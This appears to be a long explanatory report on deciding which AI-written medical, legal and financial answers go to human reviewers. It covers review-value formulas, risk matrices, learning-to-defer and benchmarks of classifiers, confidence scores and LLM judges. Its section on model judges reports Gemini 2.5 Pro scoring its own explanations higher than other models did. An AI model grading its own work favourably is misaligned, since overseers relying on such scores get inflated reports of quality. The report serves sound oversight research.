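|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 4 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 30 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 47 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 75 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 60 |

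At 20% capacity, reviewers can check 144 of the 720 answers. Because 360 are wrong, even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so nearly all the answers that either ranking sent to reviewers were wrong.

The two rankings differed in how many wrong answers they left exposed. The researchers counted a wrong answer as exposed if nobody reviewed it, or if someone did but the benchmark's rules allowed no repair. Ranking by risk left 88.1% of wrong answers exposed, with about 43 repaired, while ranking by review value left 71.6% exposed, with about 102 repaired. A random order would have left 91.1% exposed, so ranking by risk was only slightly better than chance at finding errors that the benchmark counts as repairable.

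The improvement came from the order of the queue rather than from better error detection. In a separate comparison that used the same error estimates throughout, ranking by those estimates alone left 0.767 of the wrong answers exposed after repair. Multiplying the estimates by c cut this to 0.600, the lowest possible value. Review value also did better than risk ranking when only 5% of the answers were wrong, which is more realistic than half. It left 0.551 exposed, compared with 0.632.

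These results are weak evidence of how much real reviewers would gain. The researchers planted the errors and assumed the repair values, and no human reviewed the answers. The type of error also determined both the c used for ranking and whether the benchmark counted an answer as repairable. A ranking that put changed numbers first was therefore likely to do well on a measure that counted every changed number as repairable. When the researchers raised both components of c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, with 0.888 exposed under review value and 0.881 under risk ranking. With random changes of up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better in 84.3% of trials.

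The effect on severe errors matters more for a clinic. Severity-weighted exposure, which counts each unreviewed error in proportion to its severity, rose from 0.549 under risk ranking to 0.668 under review-value ranking. Review-value ranking selected almost all the answers with changed numbers, which were the least severe errors, and none of the answers with overstated scope. In a smaller test on 200 answers, where a language model estimated the error probabilities, the full formula lowered severity-weighted exposure slightly, from 0.688 to 0.643. The trade-off therefore depends partly on the error estimates.

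Part of the problem is that the benchmark gives no credit for withholding an answer. A pharmacist who sees that a reply overstates which patients can safely take a drug may lack the evidence to rewrite it, but she can still refuse to send it. In the basic rule, c should therefore be the chance that the review prevents the harm by any means, which would make c much higher for many errors that are hard to repair. But Park and colleagues' central point still holds. If a reviewer can't recognise an error, her review is a waste of time however risky the answer is, and the clinic needs another reviewer or should refuse to answer.

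### How coarse categories can reverse the order

Few organisations can give a numerical probability that an answer is wrong. Many instead use a risk matrix, a table with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour from green to red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour these tables when they have little or no data.

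A single cell can cover very different risks. For example, a cell for probabilities of 1 to 10% and losses of 100 to 1,000 would include an answer with a 2% chance of losing 200 (a risk of 4) and another with a 9% chance of losing 900 (a risk of 81). Both would have the same colour, but with the costs in the hospital example, reviewing the first would lose 3 units and reviewing the second would gain 35.5.

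Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which frequency equals a fixed number minus severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.5, and the fixed number is 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk (severity times frequency) of 0.14. The matrix rates it low because it is low on both scales. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and a risk of 0.035, but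 the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

AI answers may well follow this pattern, because developers have good reason to work hardest on the questions where a mistake would be most dangerous. A matrix could then fill the review queue with answers that are rated as severe but are almost never wrong.

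The problem was milder in real data. Vatanpour and colleagues applied a risk matrix to 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, every infection in the medium category had a higher calculated risk than any in the low category. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the researchers could produce a reversal only by adding hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions rather than determine them.

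Their matrix had more categories than Cox's example, and each step represented a tenfold increase. A clinic without data could start with a similar one. But a pharmacist who can place an answer in the "1 to 10%" row can usually give a specific estimate such as 3%, and multiplying two rough numbers avoids the reversals that the grid causes.

### Choosing among several reviewers

The basic rule extends to several reviewers. Each reviewer has a cost and, for each answer, a correction chance, and the clinic picks the one with the highest net benefit. If no reviewer has a positive net benefit, the clinic releases the answer, or refuses to give one if the risk is unacceptable. For the dose change, a family doctor with a correction chance of 0.5 and a cost of 5 gives a net benefit of 20. A pharmacist who specialises in kidney disease, with a correction chance of 0.8 and a cost of 12, gives 28.

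The payroll formula shows why the reviewer matters as much as the score. Its benefit of 10 depends on a reviewer who understands overtime rules. A doctor who would notice 5% of such errors would prevent a loss of 1.5 at a cost of 5, so sending her the formula would be a mistake even though its risk is fairly high.

Machine-learning researchers study these choices under the name "learning to defer", where a model defers by handing a case to a human instead of deciding it. The oldest method defers whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, but this doesn't account for how good the human is. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use a classifier, which makes predictions, and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle a case. To minimise errors, the rejector should defer when the expert is at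 least as likely to be right as the classifier.

Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about one case and an expert 60%, while for a second case the figures are 95% and 99%. A rule that defers to the expert whenever the model's confidence is below 80% would send her the first case, where she is less accurate than the model, and keep the second, where she is more accurate. The best rule would send her only the second case, provided her advantage is large enough to justify any time or money spent on asking her.

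Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rejector together, on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's decision. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert is always right on the larger one. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group while the rejector sends the larger one to the expert.

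The expert may also have information that the model lacks. In the apixaban case, the software was never given the reduced dose. A rejector could still learn from past cases that pharmacists are often right about blood thinners when the model is wrong, and so defer to them.

In the standard theory, the expert decides in place of the model, but a reviewer starts from the model's draft, and automation bias may lead her to accept an error she would not have made herself. Records of decisions that people made without a draft could therefore overstate how many errors they will correct when they review one. Most of the theory also concerns choices from a short list of labels, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", whereas a written answer can contain both correct and incorrect statements.

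Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, extended the method to teams whose members have different specialities and biases. Their system can choose one person or a committee, and it can limit the committee's size and account for each member's cost. They tested it on posts that might contain offensive language, first with synthetic reviewers and then with labels from crowdworkers. It was more accurate than the classifier alone and than existing methods for allocating tasks to crowdworkers. Variants designed for fairness also reduced the differences between dialect groups.

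A second reviewer helps only if she notices errors that the first one misses. If two family doctors each correct half of the errors in dose changes, and their mistakes are independent, together they correct 75%. The net benefit rises from 20 to 27.5, after subtracting the second doctor's fee of 5. If both doctors miss the same errors because neither can see the patient's current prescription, the second review adds a fee without correcting any more errors.

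In that situation the clinic should spend its money on better information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a system that chooses both a reviewer and what extra information to give that reviewer. Extra information is worth having only if it cuts the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose opening the full patient record takes doctor's time worth 3 units, on the same scale as the loss, and raises her chance of correcting an error from 0.5 to 0.8. This prevents a further expected loss of 15 for the dose change but only 0.3 for the statin explanation, so the record is worth opening only for the dose change. The best reviewer without the record may not be the best one with it, because some people make better use of the same information.

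Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, training can find the best assignment among several experts, even when the model is already finished and only the assignment remains to be learned. Most clinics are in that position because they buy a model and can't retrain it. However, the proofs take the penalty for using each expert as given, so they don't rule out a poor assignment if a clinic has misjudged how often its pharmacists are right.

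### When reviewers have limited hours

If one reviewer is better than everyone else at everything, the rules described so far would send her every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) address this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* with a method called DeCCaF. Most of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

The difficulty arises, for example, when a clinic has two answers to review and the family doctor and the kidney pharmacist each have time for only one. Both answers have a risk of 50. Reviewing the first, the dose change, is worth 20 if the doctor does it and 28 if the pharmacist does. The second answer is about adding a diuretic to lithium. The doctor would correct only 20% of errors in it and the pharmacist 70%, so reviewing it is worth 5 with the doctor and 23 with the pharmacist.

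If the dose change arrives first and goes to the best reviewer, the pharmacist takes it and the doctor gets the lithium answer, for a total of 33. Swapping them gives 43. The pharmacist is better at both, but she does the most good by reviewing the lithium answer, where the doctor is weakest. To find the better arrangement, the clinic has to look at both answers before assigning either.

DeCCaF does this for whole batches of cases. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraud. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, and needs only one analyst's past decision on each training case. A standard optimisation program then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps all analysts within their workload limits. Managers set these limits for each batch, so the system doesn't need retraining when an analyst goes on holiday.

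Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Of these, 1.1% are fraudulent. A separate model flags suspicious applications, and either one of nine analysts or a classifier decides each alert. The analysts are also synthetic. Each is a formula that replaces the correct decision with the wrong one, with a probability that depends on the application's details and the alert model's score. The researchers simulated the analysts because they found no large public dataset with decisions by several real experts.

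The researchers created six scenarios by combining two false alarm rates for the alert model (5% and 15%) with three costs for a missed fraud (about 88, 17.5 and 3.5 times the cost of wrongly rejecting a customer). Each scenario had 25 variations, combining five random histories of who had reviewed which alerts with five sets of workload limits. There were about 2,900 past decisions per analyst to learn from. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. In the "next best" method, each alert goes to the analyst with the highest estimated accuracy, or to the analyst with the next highest if the first has reached their workload limit.

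| False alarm rate | Cost of a missed fraud relative to a wrong rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Next best | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

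Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than the next-best method in five of the six scenarios. In the first row of results, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations, too few to show a difference.

In both scenarios where a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a false alarm, the model of the analysts' accuracy did worse than chance at ranking which of their decisions were likely to be correct. DeCCaF still cut costs by about 15% in one of them compared with random assignment, perhaps because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier. A clinic could easily misread such a result as evidence that the system can identify what each pharmacist is best at.

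The simulation is better evidence that optimising whole batches can help than of how much it would help in practice. Synthetic analysts don't get tired or rush. Their errors also follow a stable formula based on data available to the assignment model, while a real pharmacist's errors might depend on a night shift that no database records. To test how well the system matches alerts to people, the researchers also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts to decide, the same share as each analyst, but a bank would probably let the classifier decide far more.

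### Should medical answers simply go to a doctor?

Most organisations use a fixed rule, such as sending medical answers to a doctor. Like the written lists, the rule needs no past data, and a patient or an inspector can find out who was responsible without understanding a statistical model.

Licensing is a strong reason to keep some fixed rules. If the law requires a physician to approve a change of dose, the mathematics must exclude a specialist nurse from the list of people who can give final approval, even if she would catch more of the errors. She could still check the draft before the physician does, if the extra corrections justify her time. But a licence is only a minimum qualification. A dermatologist and a kidney specialist both hold one, and a rule that requires only a doctor treats them as equally good at judging a kidney dose.

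Learned assignment can use such differences, but measuring them takes far more data than most clinics have. If 5% of answers are wrong, a pharmacist who reviews 300 answers sees about 15 errors. If she corrects nine, her measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%. A colleague who corrects 12 of 15 might be better or just luckier, and dividing the errors by subject would leave only two or three in each category. The synthetic analysts each had roughly ten times as many past decisions, and the researchers knew the right answer in every case.

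Clinics often don't know the right answer and have to rely on their reviewers' judgments. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, show how this can go wrong with an example in which every reviewer is always right on one group of cases and right only half the time on the other. If 80% of the reviewers are weak on the first group and the other 20% are weak on the second, random assignment gives 60% accuracy on the first group and 90% on the second. Training the system on those decisions doesn't close the gap, because it treats the team's output as the truth and can penalise the few reviewers who were right.

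Keswani and colleagues start by matching reviewers to cases by background, much as a fixed rule does, and let the system learn from there. They tested this on two tasks and found that it could handle biased and inaccurate reviewers. A clinic could likewise send kidney questions to its kidney pharmacist from the start, and change the assignments only when it has enough checked cases to justify it.

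When workloads are uneven, a fixed rule such as "medical goes to a doctor" may leave one doctor with 60 drafts while a qualified pharmacist has none. Sharing answers among everyone with the right licence and training would help, even if the clinic didn't know how accurate each reviewer was.

Learned assignment can be unfair in a less visible way. Alves and colleagues point out that it may give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose results then look worse than those of colleagues with easier work. For instance, a pharmacist might correct 80% of ordinary errors and 50% of difficult ones, while her colleague corrects 70% of ordinary ones. If she gets only difficult drafts and he gets only ordinary ones, her recorded rate will be 50% and his 70%. A manager who used these figures in an annual review would penalise the better pharmacist.

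Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare people on similar work. These cases also provide fresh data for retraining, since people's accuracy changes over time. But some answers then go to a weaker reviewer. For example, if the dose change goes to the family doctor instead of the kidney pharmacist, its review is worth 20 instead of 28. A clinic could avoid much of that loss by having the pharmacist recheck the most severe of the random cases before the answers go out.

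## Benchmark tests: do automatic scores find the harmful answers?

To decide whether to review an answer, a clinic needs software to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong and how serious an error would be, because no one has read it yet. Researchers test such estimates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known correct results. A good benchmark result can mean that the software recognised a domain (the apixaban reply is about medication), recognised an error (the dose is wrong), or predicted harm (an 82-year-old who takes twice her dose may bleed). A company can therefore truthfully report that its classifier finds 95% of medical answers without having tested whether it finds the wrong ones.

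### Topic and safety classifiers

Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, checks a user's message, alone or with a model's reply, against a written list of hazards. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", plus the code of any hazard it finds. Developers can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. Since 2024 the list has included "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice and claims that something dangerous is safe.

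The category comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. MLCommons also uses the category in AILuminate, a benchmark that sends test prompts to chatbots and counts the replies that break its rules. Because AILuminate grades chatbots, its grades are weak evidence of how well a classifier would sort a clinic's answers.

Developers test a classifier by comparing its labels with those of people who judged whether each text belongs in a category. These people don't need to know whether the advice is right. The apixaban draft gives dosing advice whether it names 5 mg or 2.5 mg, so even a perfect classifier would score the two versions alike. Specialised advice is also only one of about a dozen hazards, and a classifier's overall accuracy mostly reflects its performance on the others, such as violence and hate. A clinic considering a classifier should ask for its recall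 and false alarm rate on specialised advice alone.

Results can differ widely between categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests safety filters on risks drawn from written policies in several domains, including the rules of the American Bar Association and the State Bar of California. On one set of 12 legal risks, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an average recall of 39%, with 100% for one risk and zero for another. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, averaged 57%. Newer versions aren't always better. In a law-domain comparison, the second version of Llama Guard averaged 0.66 and the fourth 0.60, where 1 is a perfect score. Most of these risks probably concern breaches of professional rules, so the figures don't apply to specialised advice.

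Like the written lists, a topic label does not reflect the error rate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations, in batches of 25 with different instructions. One batch contained four serious hallucinations (statements with no basis in the transcript). Another, for which the model was told to extract a list of facts first, contained 25 serious hallucinations, though a topic classifier would have labelled both batches medical.

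### The model's own confidence

Unlike a topic label, a confidence score is meant to track how likely an answer is to be wrong. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model for a percentage. Engineers can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, but these can be low just because the same advice can be worded in many ways.

A more careful method has the model answer the same question several times. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

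H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the clinic's model drafts ten replies about the missed tablet. If five advise taking one tablet now, three skipping the dose and two taking a double dose, H is about 1.03. If all ten give the same advice, H is zero.

Comparing the ten drafts can catch errors that the model makes on only some attempts, but not errors it makes every time, such as the apixaban error. All ten drafts would probably repeat the 5 mg dose, so the clinic would see perfect agreement.

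The confident errors that Tahermazandarani and colleagues found came from exam questions, which make calibration easy to measure because each has one correct option. A letter advising a tenant about her lease might make 20 separate claims. If each is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole letter has about a 67% chance of being right. A confidence figure for the whole letter has to account for this. Someone must also decide what counts as a wrong letter before the figure can be tested, for example whether one misspelt case name is enough.

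Another way to look for uncertainty is to change details that shouldn't matter. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists picked ten such changes for each of 100 clinical cases, such as an addition to the patient's medical history that leaves the right advice the same. Every model did worse on the altered cases. A clinic could run this check without knowing the right answer, and a recommendation that changes after an irrelevant edit deserves suspicion. But the result describes average performance and doesn't show whether the answers that change are also the wrong ones.

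### Models that grade answers

Many developers use a second model to grade the first model's answer, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and a scoring guide, and returns a score or a verdict. Some developers use several judges and take the majority vote.

A unanimous panel can still be wrong, since models trained on much the same text may share the same mistaken belief. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a score for how far to trust a panel's verdict on a single item. It combines three signals:

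- how evenly the panel is split, after allowing for each judge's habits
- how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict
- how much the verdicts change when the answers appear in a different order or the scoring guide changes

Ba and colleagues convert each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1, here called u, c and s, and combine them as

score = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

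Percentiles of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 give a score of 0.71, while their plain average is 0.63, so one strong warning raises the score more than it would raise an average.

The researchers tested the score on five general benchmarks, where the panel had to choose between two options and they knew the right choice. The last column below gives a rough estimate, based on their figures, of how many wrong verdicts a human would see by checking the riskier half of the items.

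| Benchmark | Wrong panel verdicts | Wrong verdicts in the safer half | Share of wrong verdicts in the riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23% | 6% | 86% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19% | 8% | 80% |
| Chatbot Arena (which reply people prefer) | 34% | 20% | 72% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37% | 24% | 68% |
| LLMEval² (mixed tasks, 40 test items) | 21% | 16% | 62% |

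A random half of the answers would contain 50% of the wrong verdicts, so the score is clearly useful, especially for questions with a definite answer. It also did better than four simpler measures of uncertainty on every benchmark. But reviewing half of all answers is far beyond most clinics' capacity, and would still miss a seventh of the wrong verdicts on exam questions. The benchmarks mix many subjects, so they can't show whether the score works as well on medical, legal or financial answers.

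In finance, *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa's research group, compared models' scores directly with experts'. It asked five models to explain what makes some kinds of merchant riskier than others, from grocery stores to betting sites. The same models then graded one another's explanations from 0 to 10, ten times each, and 26 payment-industry experts graded them with the same scoring guide. The models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts'.

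Subtracting 0.46 points from every score would not reliably correct the judges' excess marks, because the judges differed in how they scored their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanations 0.77 points higher than the other models did, and GPT-5.1 scored its own 0.33 points lower. Hiding which model wrote each explanation reduced these gaps by about a quarter. If a bank releases anything that scores 7 or more, an explanation that experts would score at 6.7 could pass or fail depending on which model grades it.

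Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, had four models grade investment-banking drafts on seven qualities, from factual accuracy to whether a banker could use the draft. All four judges ranked the same model last, about a point below the others on a five-point scale. They agreed much less on individual drafts. On usefulness, one of the qualities with the highest agreement, the average correlation between two judges was 0.52, so one judge's marks account for only about 27% of the variation in another's. Such judges may help a bank choose a model, but they are a weak basis for deciding which drafts to hold for human review.

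In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice section, but all of them failed the written section, where candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. The official examining committee and language models both graded these judgments, and the language models' marks often differed from the committee's. The judgments cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly. A busy lawyer can also miss these faults when a draft is fluent.

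Model judges can do much better when they have a detailed checklist. Wu and colleagues used models to check whether an AI system's advice included each action that specialists had rated for that case. On 1,410 such checks, the models' agreement with three physicians averaged a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. But specialists had spent many hours preparing those checklists, and nobody prepares one before a patient writes to her clinic. These results therefore don't show that a model could grade a new reply equally well.

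In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) tried to score harm without a checklist. One model answered 3,000 medical benchmark questions. A jury of five models, including the one that wrote the answers, then rated the 2,849 answers that weren't blank from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information, needless cost and restricting a patient's choices. The software flagged an answer as critical if the median of the five ratings for any kind of harm reached 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of answers about clinical cases and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts.

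The researchers point out that those percentages aren't rates of harm, because there are no doctors' labels to check them against. They also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, although the questions come with an answer key. The jurors' instructions described ratings up to 0.5 as "acceptable", so a median of 0.4 could flag an answer over concerns the jurors considered minor.

The jurors also disagreed about what counts as harmful. One model's ratings for false information averaged 0.4 times the jury's mean, and another's ratings for social harm were about twice the mean. Using the median reduces the effect of one outlying juror, but it can't correct a mistake that three jurors share. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report that jurors rated critical answers 1.7 to 2.3 times as high as low-harm ones. This comparison is partly circular, since the same ratings determined which answers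 were critical.

### What experts found when they rated severity

To test whether a score finds harmful answers, researchers need something to compare it with, usually experts' ratings of how much harm an answer could do. Asgari and colleagues produced one of the larger sets of ratings. They recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to each of 450 notes, to compare it sentence by sentence with the transcript it came from. They counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

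The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. They also found that the notes left out relevant information from 1,712 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. The notes came from a single model whose instructions changed between rounds, so the overall rates describe a product under development.

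Major hallucinations were so rare that even an excellent score would produce mostly false alarms. A score that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other sentences would flag about 720 sentences, but only 76 of those would contain a major hallucination, a precision of around 11%. It would also miss all 286 major omissions, because it can only flag sentences that are in the note.

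Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in medical advice. Their benchmark, NOHARM, consists of 100 cases based on questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists, plus the 1,000 altered versions. Software generated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one. The researchers checked which actions 20 general-purpose models and four clinical search tools recommended. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Giving no advice would have led to such an error in 37% of cases.

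Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The software probably overcounted them somewhat, because it often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Even so, this is a problem for most automatic scores, which can miss omissions. If a reply about chest pain gives sound advice on diet and exercise but never tells the patient to call an ambulance, every sentence in it may be true. The reply would pass a fact-check, and the model's confidence in each statement could be both high and justified. A judge would detect the omission only if it independently worked out what a good reply should contain.

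A second model may help more by rewriting the answer than by scoring it. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's advice, the results improved if the final reviewer was a strong model. Reviewing another model's work also beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on their combined measure of accuracy and completeness.

### How far the experts agreed

Disagreement between experts limits how well any score can match their ratings. If two doctors agree on whether an error is severe in 80% of cases, a score that copies the first doctor perfectly will match the second only 80% of the time. Nobody could tell from that result whether the score or the second doctor was wrong.

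NOHARM reports 95.5% agreement among its physicians, but they could count as agreeing while differing on the severity of harm. The physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, and the researchers counted them as agreeing if their three ratings fell within three neighbouring points. Three physicians who rated a blood test 7, 8 and 9 would therefore count as agreeing, even though those ratings mean that leaving the test out could do mild, moderate and severe harm respectively.

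In 84% of cases the ratings were identical or a single rating differed by one point. That is much closer agreement, but one point can still separate moderate from severe, and NOHARM gives a severe error three times the weight of a moderate one. Wu and colleagues describe ratings of severe harm as noisy. They classified an error as severe only when all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a level. This makes the severe label more trustworthy, but an error that only two of the three considered severe counts as moderate.

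The kappa of 0.78 between physicians measures how consistently they judged whether a piece of advice had included a given action. Severity is harder to judge, and the kappa does not show whether they agreed on it.

Asgari and colleagues had a senior clinician settle disagreements between the two doctors, but their article doesn't say how often the doctors disagreed. It is therefore hard to know how many of the 84 major hallucinations another pair of doctors would have called minor. After the doctors' review, two of the authors scored how much harm each major error could do.

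In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, only one clinician had to rate each deliberately wrong next step, so disagreement between clinicians could go undetected. Clinicians rated 259 of these steps and judged 13 of them harmless.

A clinic that wants to test its own score should have at least two qualified people rate the same answers separately and record their ratings before discussing them. If most of the answers in a sample of 200 are correct, the raters might see only ten errors, too few to measure agreement on severity. The clinic would do better to have them rate every error it can find from the past year.

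### From errors to harm

The table sorts these tests by domain. "None" means only that none of these studies ran such a test.

| Domain | Recognising the domain | Recognising an error | Predicting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | Confidence compared with exam answers (Tahermazandarani and colleagues); model judges with a specialist checklist (Wu and colleagues) | Harm ratings by a jury of models, with no doctors' ratings to check them (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa) |
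| Law | A related task, recognising legal risks (*Poly-Guard*) | Model judges compared with an exam committee (Karp and colleagues) | None |
| Finance | None | Model judges compared with 26 payment experts, on the quality of explanations (Wang and colleagues) | None |

Wang and colleagues also compared the explanations with payment records, which show how risky the merchants were but not whether anyone was harmed by relying on an explanation.

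The right-hand column is the emptiest, partly because harm depends on what happens after the answer. The same wrong dose may badly hurt a patient who takes it but not one who checks the label on the box first. Experts rate the harm that could happen, usually assuming that someone follows the advice.

A clinic might try to close this gap by training a score on its own records of harm. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) explains how such a score can go wrong when past decisions have affected the outcomes. Suppose a clinic's model writes 1,000 replies about blood thinners, and 20 would hurt a patient if nobody checked them. Pharmacists review every reply and stop 18 of the harmful ones, so the records contain two cases of harm. Nobody reviews the model's 1,000 replies about vitamin supplements, and five patients are harmed. A score trained on these records would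 rate supplements as more dangerous than blood thinners. If the clinic used that score to decide what to review, it would release the blood-thinner replies unchecked.

The clinic needs to predict the harm each answer would do if no one reviewed it. Zhang and Coston write this as E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without intervention and X is what the clinic knows about the case. The clinic's records instead give E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever the clinic did at the time.

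The simplest remedy is to train the score only on answers that went out unreviewed. This works if some answers of every kind went out unreviewed, and if they didn't differ from the reviewed ones in ways the records don't show. Neither is true of the blood-thinner replies. Releasing some of them at random to collect the missing data would be hard to defend, so the clinic would have to save each draft as the model wrote it and ask experts how much harm it would have done.

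Clinics that have an AI system build the score should check this point in particular. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write prediction software for such cases but didn't mention the problem in the request. In the healthcare example, none of the six models in the first round handled it correctly, and the five newer ones did so in only 2% of their attempts. When the instructions spelled out the target, the assumption it needs and the method, 99% to 100% of the attempts were right.

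## Records of deployed systems: scores compared with what happened

Hospitals and banks have used automatic scores for years, and their records test such scores harder than exam questions do. Patients, for example, write in slang, leave out details and sometimes mention the alarming symptom in the last line.

### Hazards in Medicaid patients' messages

The closest match to a sensitivity score in daily use is software that flags patients' messages that signal danger. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested 13 such tools on 2,000 text messages from 1,679 patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The patients lived in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, and sent the messages to their care network between January 2023 and November 2025. The researchers left out messages that were only about appointments,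 bills or refills.

Three physicians from the network read each message separately, without seeing any AI output, and decided whether it described a hazard, such as an overdose or a heart problem. The majority decided the label, and a senior physician settled remaining disagreements. The physicians' first judgments agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, and they found hazards in 165 messages, or 8.2%.

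| Tool | Hazards flagged | Hazards missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 162 | 10 | 23% |
| Keyword rules | 10 | 155 | 32 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 116 | 237 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 112 | 252 | 17% |
| Word-scoring model, original threshold | 160 | 5 | 1,665 | 9% |
| Word-scoring model, higher threshold | 141 | 24 | 1,317 | 10% |
| Any message that two or more of the 13 tools flag | 155 | 10 | 1,601 | 9% |

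Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 14% of the messages and caught only 49 of the 165 hazards, despite instructions to err towards escalation. Flagging 14% at random would have caught about 24. The model caught about twice as many, but still far too few for a clinic to rely on.

The last two rows met the researchers' target of at least 80% recall, with clinicians reviewing every flagged message, but clinicians would have to read most of the messages. The word-scoring model at its higher threshold flags 73% of messages and catches 85% of the hazards, while reading a random 73% would catch about 73%. Under the two-tool rule, clinicians would read 878 of every 1,000 messages. At the 268 seconds per reply that Stanford's clinicians took, this would take 65 hours, compared with 74 hours for all 1,000, and the unread messages would still contain five hazards. Of the messages that this rule would release, 4.1%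 described a hazard, which is half the overall rate but still too high to call them low-risk.

Basu and colleagues also set a standard of at least 80% recall and a false alarm rate of at most 20% for software that works without a physician. None of the tools met it, and neither did any of 217 voting schemes or 156 two-stage combinations.

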